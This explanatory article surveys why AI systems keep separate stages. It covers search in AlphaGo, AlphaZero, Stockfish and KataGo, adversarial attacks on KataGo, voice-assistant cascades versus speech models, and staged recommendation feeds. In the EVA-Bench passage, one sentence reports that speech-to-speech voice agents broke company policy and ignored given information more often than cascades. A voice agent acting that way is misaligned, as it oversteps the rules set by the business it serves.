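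In 2026, dedicated extractors are therefore often language models themselves. Mastercard uses one with 8 billion weights to extract merchants' names from transaction records, with an F1 of about 97. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tests possible replacements with as few as 270 million weights, because even small savings per transaction add up. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that specially trained models with under a billion weights rival the largest general models at extracting relations when the general models are given no examples.

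Parsers also remain useful to people who want the parse itself. Glavaš and Vulić limited their conclusion to practical language tasks and called the value of explicit grammar in linguistics self-evident. *CAIT* (2026) offers researchers a new parser and tagger for conversations between children and adults. Stanza makes systematic errors on these conversations, probably because it was trained on standard written text.

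## What Go and chess programs dropped and why they kept search

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of board-game programs that each used less human knowledge than the one before. It first stopped using recorded human games and most of the hand-chosen inputs, and later removed the rules from the part of the program that plans ahead. But all the programs still used search, comparing many possible continuations before choosing a move. The strongest chess programs of 2026 also use search.

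### Two ways to shrink the problem

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 80 moves. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, a player has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. No computer can examine every sequence of moves, but a program can reduce the depth of its search by stopping after a few moves and estimating who is winning. It can also reduce the breadth by ignoring moves that look bad.

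Chess programs did both with hand-written knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how this worked in Stockfish, a free program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). To evaluate a position, Stockfish added up features such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, each multiplied by a weight set partly by hand.

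Stockfish's search used alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the decision. Suppose White has already found a move that loses nothing and is now considering another that lets Black capture the queen for free. The program needn't examine Black's other replies to the second move, because it is already worse than the first. Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts, including one based on the assumption that passing is always worse than making a move, which is false in some endgames.

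Nobody had found a good hand-written evaluation for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, attributes this to the game's subtlety. The best Go programs before 2016 used Monte Carlo tree search instead. They played thousands of quick games from a position to the end, partly at random, and favoured moves that led to more wins. This made them as good as strong amateurs.

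### The parts of AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained AlphaGo's parts one after another (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016).

The policy network gives each legal move a probability. It learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet server, and training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights so that it won more often. After this training, the copy won over 80% of its games against the original.

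The value network estimates who will win from a given position. At first it trained on complete human games and partly memorised their results, because consecutive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner. The team fixed this by having the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.

The last learned part, the rollout policy, chooses moves using small patterns of stones. It predicts human moves only 24% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. That is fast enough for AlphaGo to use it to play a game out to the end, which is called a rollout.

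The policy network's input was 48 grids, each the size of the board. The first 12 mainly recorded where the stones were and how recently each was played. The rest contained facts the programmers thought would be useful, such as how many empty points touch a group of stones, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder would work. A ladder is a chase in which one player threatens capture at every move and the other keeps escaping by adding one stone, sometimes across the whole board.

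As in the speech pipelines, a better part could make the whole system worse. The policy network trained only on human games worked better inside AlphaGo than the copy that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose a wider variety of promising moves, which gives the search more to compare. A larger network that averaged its answers over eight rotations and reflections of the board won 69% of games against the standard policy network without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo, because it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5.

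### How the search chooses

AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations through thousands of simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position *s* and repeatedly follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P, called the prior, is the probability the policy network assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have followed the move, and the sum counts the simulations through all the moves b from that position. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the search visits them.

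Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations from it. The numbers here are invented.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.38 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | −0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation follows B because the search has examined it less. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, AlphaGo takes the mean of the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout. If that mean is −0.8, B's average falls from 0.20 to 0.17 and its total to 0.68, so the following simulation goes to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few unusual results can distort an average.

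In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in a formal match, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's strength with some parts missing, using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Version, on a single machine | Elo rating |
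|---|---|
| All parts | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
| Simple patterns in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The policy network needed search to beat the best earlier program, which had a rating of 1,929. Removing the rollouts weakened AlphaGo more than removing the value network did, even though rollouts were the older and cruder technique. The hand-chosen inputs also mattered. When the policy network received only the first 12 input grids, its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but AlphaGo won just 34% of games against the standard version.

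These tests would have been a poor guide to DeepMind's next published program, which used neither the rollouts nor the extra inputs and was far stronger.

### What each successor removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced that program, AlphaGo Zero. It started with random weights and learned only by playing against itself. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks and took 17 input grids instead of 48. Sixteen gave the positions of each side's stones over the last eight turns, and the other showed whose turn it was.

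The search chooses every move during training, so each position produces two lessons. One is the share of visits π that the search gave each move. The other is the final result z, which is +1 or −1. If the network's own move probabilities are p and its predicted result is v, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages large weights θ. Because of the second term, if the network gave a move a 10% probability but the search spent 60% of its visits there, training raises the move's probability. The improved network then makes the search better, which gives the network better training targets.

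The search makes discrete choices between moves, so it is not differentiable. Training therefore uses the search's output as the network's target rather than sending gradients through the search.

Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to multiply its training examples and vary its evaluations. AlphaZero dropped these steps because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. It also allowed for draws and used the same search settings for every game, apart from the amount of random exploration. It still trained a separate network for each game.

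All these programs used the exact rules in their search to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. One part of the network turns the board into a list of numbers, and another predicts how a move would change that list. The numbers don't have to correspond to pieces or squares, as long as they help predict good moves and results. MuZero also learned to play video games from the picture on the screen, without being given rules to plan with.

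| Program | What it dropped | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, most input grids, rollouts, separate policy and value networks | Rules, scoring, the layout and symmetries of the board, the search method |
| AlphaZero | Go symmetries, search settings for each game | Rules, a way to encode positions and moves, the search method |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Real games to learn from, with their results, and the search method |

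### Matches and training

The table lists the main results. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo Master, a later version, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Elmo was a champion shogi program.

| Program | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Lee Sedol | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | 0 | 0 |
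| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| AlphaZero | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Stockfish | 155 | 839 | 6 |

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and a larger version played 29 million in 40 days. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. In the 2017 experiments, it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* reports that the final version's full training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

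AlphaGo Zero dropped human knowledge but also had a better network, so its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee can't be credited to the first change alone. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same training games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so better network design may explain most of that gap.

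The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer test. Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used the older inputs and rollouts. It lost 89–11, though the match doesn't show which of these three differences made it weaker.

In another experiment, the team trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network (54% against 49%), but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training, so predicting human moves well was evidently a poor measure of playing strength.

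The first chess match drew criticism because both programs had exactly one minute per move, which prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. The 2018 match used a normal time limit of three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish did better with a book of prepared openings but still lost. The programs ran on very different hardware, so the matches don't compare them at equal computing power.

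### Why search stayed

Silver and colleagues also measured how much search contributed to the final AlphaGo Zero. Its rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 without search, when it played whichever move the network gave the highest probability.

The network alone was still strong, rated less than 100 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. But adding search raised its rating by 2,130 points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although the formula is not reliable for such large gaps.

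Programs probably kept search because the network does the same amount of calculation for every position, however difficult. A position in chess or Go can depend on one exact sequence of moves, and a small change elsewhere on the board can make that sequence fail. The network evaluates such a position by its resemblance to those it was trained on, while search can play out the sequence and check whether it works. Search suits board games unusually well because a program can try any move exactly, with little computation and without consequences, which an AI agent acting in the world often cannot do.

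Search also produced the training targets for AlphaGo Zero's network. Without search, the network would have had no move probabilities stronger than its own to imitate.

Learning reduced the number of positions the programs had to search. In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero spent much more computation on each position, but its network directed the search to better moves. In later tests, chess24 reported, AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but lost with a thirtieth.

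### Grandmaster chess without search

Larger networks can now play chess very well without searching. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. The program played the move with the best predicted evaluation and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

The network still relied on search to learn this, because Stockfish had searched to produce the evaluations in the training data. The method therefore moved the computation from play to training, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes it as distilling a search-based program into a network.

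The transformer received only the current position as input, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. In easily won games, it could rate several moves as certain wins and might switch between plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in some of these cases.

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's published method, has also produced a network, BT4, that plays well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes this play as grandmaster-level. In the paper's test against a person, BT4 won all five games, but the opponent's rating was only a little over 2100, well below the 2500 a grandmaster needs. And BT4 learned from games in which the program searched before every move.

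Networks can sometimes recognise things that are hard to find by search. In a chess fortress, one side has more pieces but can never break through. A search may have to look very far ahead before the lack of progress becomes obvious. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* gives an example in which its network found the only move that reached a fortress and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

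Still, grandmaster level is a modest standard for a chess program. Deep Blue, which used search and a hand-written evaluation, beat the human world champion in 1997, and programs have improved much since.

### A small network inside Stockfish

Engineered chess programs stayed competitive after AlphaZero's victories. Leela beat Stockfish in the TCEC final in 2019 and again in early 2020, the first titles for a program built around a neural network. Stockfish regained the title in July 2020, when its evaluation function was still written by hand.

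Stockfish's developers then replaced much of that evaluation with a small neural network and kept the alpha-beta search. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* notes that Stockfish first used the network successfully in Season 19, which began in August 2020. The design, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from shogi programs.

NNUE is fast because consecutive positions are nearly the same. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, one input switches off and another switches on, so the program can adjust the first layer's previous result instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough on an ordinary processor to evaluate the huge number of positions that alpha-beta search examines. AlphaZero's much larger network would have been far too slow for this.

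Stockfish has since dropped its hand-written evaluation completely, and its network trains largely on positions from the Leela project. But it is a hybrid system, because programmers still design and tune the search, including its many rules for skipping unpromising moves.

The table shows selected TCEC finals, each of 100 games. The figures from Season 19 onwards come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

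| Season | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (2019) | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 |
| 17 (2020) | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 |
| 18 (2020) | Stockfish, hand-written evaluation | Leela | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 (2020) | Stockfish, with NNUE | Leela | 54.5–45.5 |
| 28 (2025) | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 (2026) | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 |

Stockfish won every season from the 18th to the 29th, which ended in April 2026. Reckless, the newcomer that displaced Leela from the final, also combines alpha-beta search with a small network. The results depend partly on the organisers' choice of hardware, because Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish runs on CPUs.

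Leela also remains competitive in other formats. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish in an event where each program faces many opponents. The two drew their match, but Stockfish dropped points against weaker programs. Stockfish won the next two such events, both in 2025.

The tournament results are therefore much stronger evidence for learned evaluation than for a fully general program. Stockfish no longer uses its developers' knowledge of what makes a good chess position, but it still benefits from their knowledge of how to search positions quickly.

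### Go knowledge returns in KataGo

The strongest public Go programs follow AlphaGo Zero's design, but one of the best, KataGo, restored some human knowledge to reduce the computation needed for training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, which learns by playing against itself, surpassed Facebook's earlier program ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo had trained on thousands of them for two weeks. Wu estimates that KataGo needed 50 times less computation.

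Much of this saving came from improvements that could work in other games too, and the rest came from techniques specific to Go. The clearest example of a Go-specific technique is an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. AlphaGo had a similar input, and AlphaGo Zero dropped it. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. KataGo's programmers could identify these stones with a few lines of code, so they had little reason to make the network learn to do it from millions of games.

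During training, KataGo also predicts additional facts about the game to help the network learn faster. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) explains that the program doesn't use these predictions when choosing moves.

This is a smaller exception to the trend than Stockfish's search. Wu's program still used no human games, and AlphaGo Zero had already shown that a network could eventually learn about ladders without help. The hand-chosen inputs mainly reduced the computation needed for training, which matters to anyone without thousands of processors.

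### Beating superhuman Go programs

Neither search nor self-play made these programs reliable in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an attacking program to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly.

Its most effective method was a cyclic attack. The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps evaluating the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. A human player learned the method and beat the program without a computer's help.

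More search made the attack less effective but did not stop it. KataGo could still lose at 10 million simulations per move, probably because its search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network is wrong about the ring in both tasks, most of the extra simulations will explore the wrong moves or misjudge the right ones.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then trained new attackers against the improved versions.

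| KataGo version | Simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May version had also trained on examples of the attack that beat the December version. Even when it ran 65,536 simulations per move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero ran in training, it lost more than half its games to an attacker that used a larger, oblong ring.

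The new attackers did win less often than the original attacker had against the undefended program, and the defensive training may have reduced the range of attacks that work. Newly trained attackers also beat versions of KataGo that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and versions that used a transformer in place of its convolutional network. They often won with positions that a human player would find easy to handle.

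## Why voice assistants and speech translation still chain separate models

As of 2026, many voice assistants and speech translators still use a cascade, in which one neural network transcribes speech and another translates the text or answers the question, although developers can now train a single model to do the whole job. Cascades need a different explanation from Stockfish, which kept a search that people had designed, because a cascade may consist entirely of trained networks.

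### Two ways to build a voice system

Suppose a caller tells an airline's assistant, "Move me to the Friday flight, my code is B D 4 7." In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the request. A language model then changes the booking and writes a reply, which a speech synthesiser turns into audio. A cascaded speech translator uses a translation model in place of the language model, and often outputs text instead of speech.

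The rival design gives the audio to the model directly. Developers usually attach an audio encoder to an existing language model, as in the speech recogniser ParaASR. Some of these speech models output text, while speech-to-speech models also output the audio of the reply. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Moshi, that can listen while it talks, with a theoretical delay of about 160 milliseconds, though it still generates text alongside the audio.

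The main argument for a single model is that it avoids error propagation, such as looking up the wrong booking because the recogniser wrote "P D 4 7". A transcript also leaves out tone, emphasis and timing. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, asked people to rate the emotions in 80 excerpts from telephone conversations. People who read transcripts that included hesitations rated the speakers as angrier than people who heard the recordings did.

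### When a transcript is enough

A single model should therefore have an advantage when the sound contains something useful that the words do not. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls this the acoustic surplus:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose callers who say "great, thanks" are sarcastic half the time, and their tone always shows whether they are. The audio then provides one bit about sarcasm and the transcript none, so the surplus is one bit. If the task is to identify the city a caller named, an accurate transcript is as informative as the recording and the surplus is zero. The surplus is never negative, because the recogniser makes the transcript from the audio.

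Billa hypothesizes that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech model and a cascade that use the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The test would be unfair if the language models differed. For example, the speech model Qwen2-Audio contains the language model Qwen2-7B. If the cascade used the newer Qwen2.5-7B, any difference in the answers might come from better reasoning rather than the audio.

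Billa tested Ultravox v0.6, Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of the first three, the matching cascade combined the speech recogniser Whisper with the model's own language model. Gemini's weights are not public, so it had no exact match. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

To measure agreement, Billa used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

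κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here, pₒ is the share of recordings on which two systems agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Ultravox and its matching cascade had a κ of 0.93 when sorting news into four topics. If the topics were equally common, the two systems would have given the same answer about 95% of the time. On common-sense questions, κ was 0.78, but it fell to 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model. Testing only the unmatched cascade would have made the two designs look less alike than they are. Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely with its matching cascade, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that should require only a transcript.

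When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they also chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, against 33% by chance. In 81% of these cases, both had recognized the words correctly. For instance, both labeled a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Those errors came from the language model, so handling the audio differently would not have prevented them.

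Billa then tested whether speech models depend on an internal version of the transcript by erasing the directions in Ultravox's and Qwen2-Audio's internal representations that predict the words. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all five tasks. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the erasure continued while the models wrote their replies and may have destroyed their ability to write. On one task, deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, guessing would score about 50%, so a score of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. A narrower erasure, aimed at the sequence of letters in the speech, still reduced Qwen2-Audio to zero on that task but left Ultravox at 63.8%, down from 86.1%.

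Noise affected the cascades less. Billa repeated the positive-or-negative test with other voices mixed in as loud as the speaker. Gemini's score fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead on clean audio to 5.6 behind.

Results were mixed on tasks that depend on tone. Gemini detected sarcasm in television clips with 68.1% accuracy, against 60.0% for the same cascade, although a better language model could explain part of that lead. Gemini and the cascade were level at recognising emotions, while the three open speech models did clearly worse than the cascade. Billa found that information about pitch and loudness was still present in the last layers of the two models examined, but that Ultravox hardly used it. Training that rewards attention to tone might therefore help more than a new design.

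### Translating speech

Translating a news story requires nearly all of its words, while a system can often identify the topic from a few. *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades with six speech models and four older direct translators, which have no large language model. The tests, called Hearing to Translate, covered 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two best speech models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in many conditions.

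In a small human evaluation, native speakers gave a leading cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and the best older direct model 78.3. Voxtral scored higher than the cascade in three of the eight language pairs.

Papi and colleagues also ran a test much like Billa's, pairing each of four speech recognisers with Qwen3, the language model that Qwen3-Omni is built on. Qwen3-Omni beat the best of these cascades on five of seven standard tests, but never by more than 1.4 points on an automatic score out of 100. These gaps are small, since even when two systems differ by two points, human judges agree with the score about which is better only about 90% of the time. With the language model held constant, the choice between a cascade and a single model evidently made little difference on clean speech.

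Papi and colleagues found that nearly all the speech models held up at least as well as the cascades under background noise, the opposite of what Billa had found. When noise obscured the speech, the recognisers often output words nobody had said, and the language models then translated those words. Both studies took their noise from the same collection and included Whisper, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. The disagreement may therefore come from the tasks, since a wrong phrase in a transcript spoils a translation but may not change a story's topic.

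Cascades translated emotional speech more consistently than every speech model except Qwen3-Omni, even though their language models never received the tone of voice. But the scores measured the quality of the written translation, so a system could do well without conveying how the speaker felt.

Hesitations and false starts also test what a transcript loses. Züfle and colleagues had people translate their 80 English excerpts into eight languages, then measured how closely each system's output matched those translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher with an automatic transcript than with the audio in every language. The gap was 2 to 6 points in six languages and far larger in Hindi and Chinese. Telling Gemini to keep the hesitations raised its Hindi score from audio by 38.6 points, so it had probably understood the speech already.

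GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, but its scores from audio were so low (14.6 in German, against 62.3 from a transcript) that it can hardly have been translating properly. In six of the eight languages, Gemini did better from audio than any of the open cascades did from automatic transcripts, so Züfle and colleagues' conclusion that cascades lead by a wide margin is too strong.

Cascades also outperformed direct systems at IWSLT, the field's main competition, in both 2024 and 2025, according to Papi and colleagues. The 2025 event attracted 32 teams, according to *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (Abdulmumin, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025). One of them, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, used both designs. *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025* (2025) describes a translation pipeline in which a language model merges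 the transcripts of several recognisers and another step refines the finished translation. The team built an end-to-end model for a separate track on following instructions, which included answering questions about speech and summarising it.

In 2026, teams again entered both designs in a task that requires translating while the speaker is still talking. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, connected a Qwen recogniser to Google's language model Gemma 4. With a delay of about two seconds, their cascade scored 28.8 BLEU from English to German, against 22.4 for the organisers' baseline, but it scored below the baseline from English to Chinese (36.0 against 40.9). For a direct entry, Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026), in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, adapted the direct model Canary and report better translations than baselines of similar size, so direct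 translation remains competitive among small models.

### Voice agents that use tools

A voice agent that changes bookings has to get details exactly right and reply before the caller loses patience. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support. Seven were cascades and three were speech-to-speech models. The other two combined a model that takes in audio with a separate synthesiser. A simulated caller went through each scenario five times with each system.

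A conversation passed on accuracy if the agent left the database in exactly the right state, followed the company's policies and pronounced details such as codes correctly. It passed on experience if the agent spoke at the right moments, made progress and kept its replies short. The table gives the share of conversations that passed.

| System | Design | Accuracy | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | Cascade | 50% | 1% |
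| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash + Conversational v3 | Cascade | 49% | 2% |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini + Aura-2 | Cascade | 21% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Audio model and synthesiser | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 47% | 57% |

Accuracy varied widely among systems of the same design, and the best systems of each design were close in accuracy. The design affected callers' experience much more, almost entirely because of timing. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool. Many cascades also failed to respond when the caller said something very short or spelled out a code.

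GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks, compared with 61% for the cascade with GPT-5.4, but it followed company policy and the information it was given less strictly, which is why their accuracy scores are so close. The speech-to-speech models as a group broke policy in more conversations than the cascades did. Bogavelli and colleagues note that this comparison may be unfair, because an agent that doesn't finish a call has fewer chances to break a rule.

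The speech-to-speech models also coped better with accents and noise. When the simulated caller had a French accent and spoke over the noise of a coffee shop, the cascades' task completion rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points, while the speech-to-speech models' average changed by no more than five points. Transcription errors probably explain much of the cascades' drop, since one wrong character makes a booking code useless. Across the seven cascades, the share of names, dates and codes that the recogniser got right had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

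EVA-Bench did not include a speech-to-speech model and a cascade built on the same language model, so the results compare products more than designs. They still show that a company choosing a voice agent in 2026 could not assume the cascade would be more accurate.

### Why the cascade lasts

The cascade's first advantage is training data. Transcribed recordings and text are plentiful, but recordings paired with translations are scarce. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and the language model that processes its transcripts was trained on far more text than anyone has recorded and translated. Attaching an audio encoder to an existing language model reduces the problem, because the combined model keeps what the language model learned from text. Papi and colleagues found that Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, whose main training included speech, tended to do better than models that added it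 later. More training on speech may therefore narrow the gap, but cascade builders can avoid that extra training.

The other advantage is that developers can replace one part without retraining the rest. In Papi and colleagues' tests, the recogniser OWSM scored 51.7 when it translated English speech by itself and 91.8 when it only transcribed the speech and the language model Aya translated the transcript. Fuxa and Macháček likewise suggest using their method with a stronger translation model for languages such as Chinese. A cascade can use a new language model as soon as it is available, whereas the builder of a speech model must first train it to handle audio.

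Two of the cascades in EVA-Bench show how much the language model matters. Both used the recogniser Nova-3, but one paired it with GPT-5.4-mini and the other with the larger GPT-5.4 and a different synthesiser. Accuracy was 21% with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one. But the system with the larger model was much worse at replying on time, and its pass rate for experience was 1%, compared with 11% for the other system.

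## Why recommendation and weather forecasting kept several stages

Voice cascades last mainly because developers can train and replace their parts separately. Recommendation systems and weather services also still run in stages, but for different reasons, even where neural networks do the work within each stage. Engineers in both fields are now trying to merge the stages.

### How YouTube chose videos

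A recommendation system picks a few items for one user out of an enormous catalogue. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes YouTube's system as two neural networks in a row. The first, candidate retrieval, reduces millions of videos to a few hundred. The second, ranking, scores each of those, and the app shows the highest-scoring ones. Large systems usually add filters, which remove items the user should not see, and re-ranking, which adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by spreading out videos from the same person.

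Retrieval takes little computation because it processes the user and the videos separately. A network turns the user's viewing history, searches and location into a list of numbers, u. Each video has its own list, v, and the product u · v measures how well the two match. Because v doesn't depend on the user, the system can store every video's list in advance and look up those nearest to u. The ranking network uses hundreds of further inputs, including how the user has responded to similar videos, so it has to run separately for each pair of user and video.

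If the ranking network takes 10 microseconds per video, scoring a catalogue of 100 million videos would take 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes, while scoring 500 candidates would take 5 milliseconds. Ten thousand processors could score the whole catalogue in a tenth of a second, but only for one user at a time. The Chinese video app Kuaishou gets more than 400,000 requests per second at its peak, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). At that rate, scoring the whole catalogue for every request would take 400 million processors, compared with 2,000 for scoring 500 candidates.

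YouTube's engineers also had no direct measure of what they wanted. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of their paper, quotes them saying they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". Ranking by clicks would favor misleading titles, so the engineers trained the ranking network to predict how long people would watch. They still spent a lot of effort engineering features by hand, mostly to describe the order of a user's past actions.

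### X dropped the features and kept the stages

Ten years later, at least one large system had dropped those features. In January 2026 X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its main feed and announced that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer adapted from the language model Grok uses the user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how likely the user is to do each of 15 things with a post, such as liking or reporting it.

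The stages around the transformer are familiar.

| Stage | What it does in X's feed |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from elsewhere that a network finds |
| First filters | Apply ten rules, removing duplicates, old posts, blocked authors, muted words and so on |
| Ranking | Predicts the 15 probabilities and adds them up with fixed weights |
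| Re-ranking | Lowers the scores of repeated authors and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Final filters | Remove deleted posts, spam, violence and repeated branches of a conversation |

X's announcement is therefore accurate about how the system judges relevance, but people still write most of the rules about what may appear. One of these rules accounts for several candidates coming from the same author. The transformer can't do this because X prevents candidates from influencing one another's scores so that the scores can be reused.

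Keeping ranking in separate steps also lets a company change the weights without retraining anything. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.05% for these actions scores 0.175, and one with 5%, 3% and 0.4% scores 0.15. If the company changes the weight of a block to −20, the scores become 0.19 and 0.27, and the second post moves ahead. Platforms make such changes often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and Twitter had already changed its published weights once before the article appeared.

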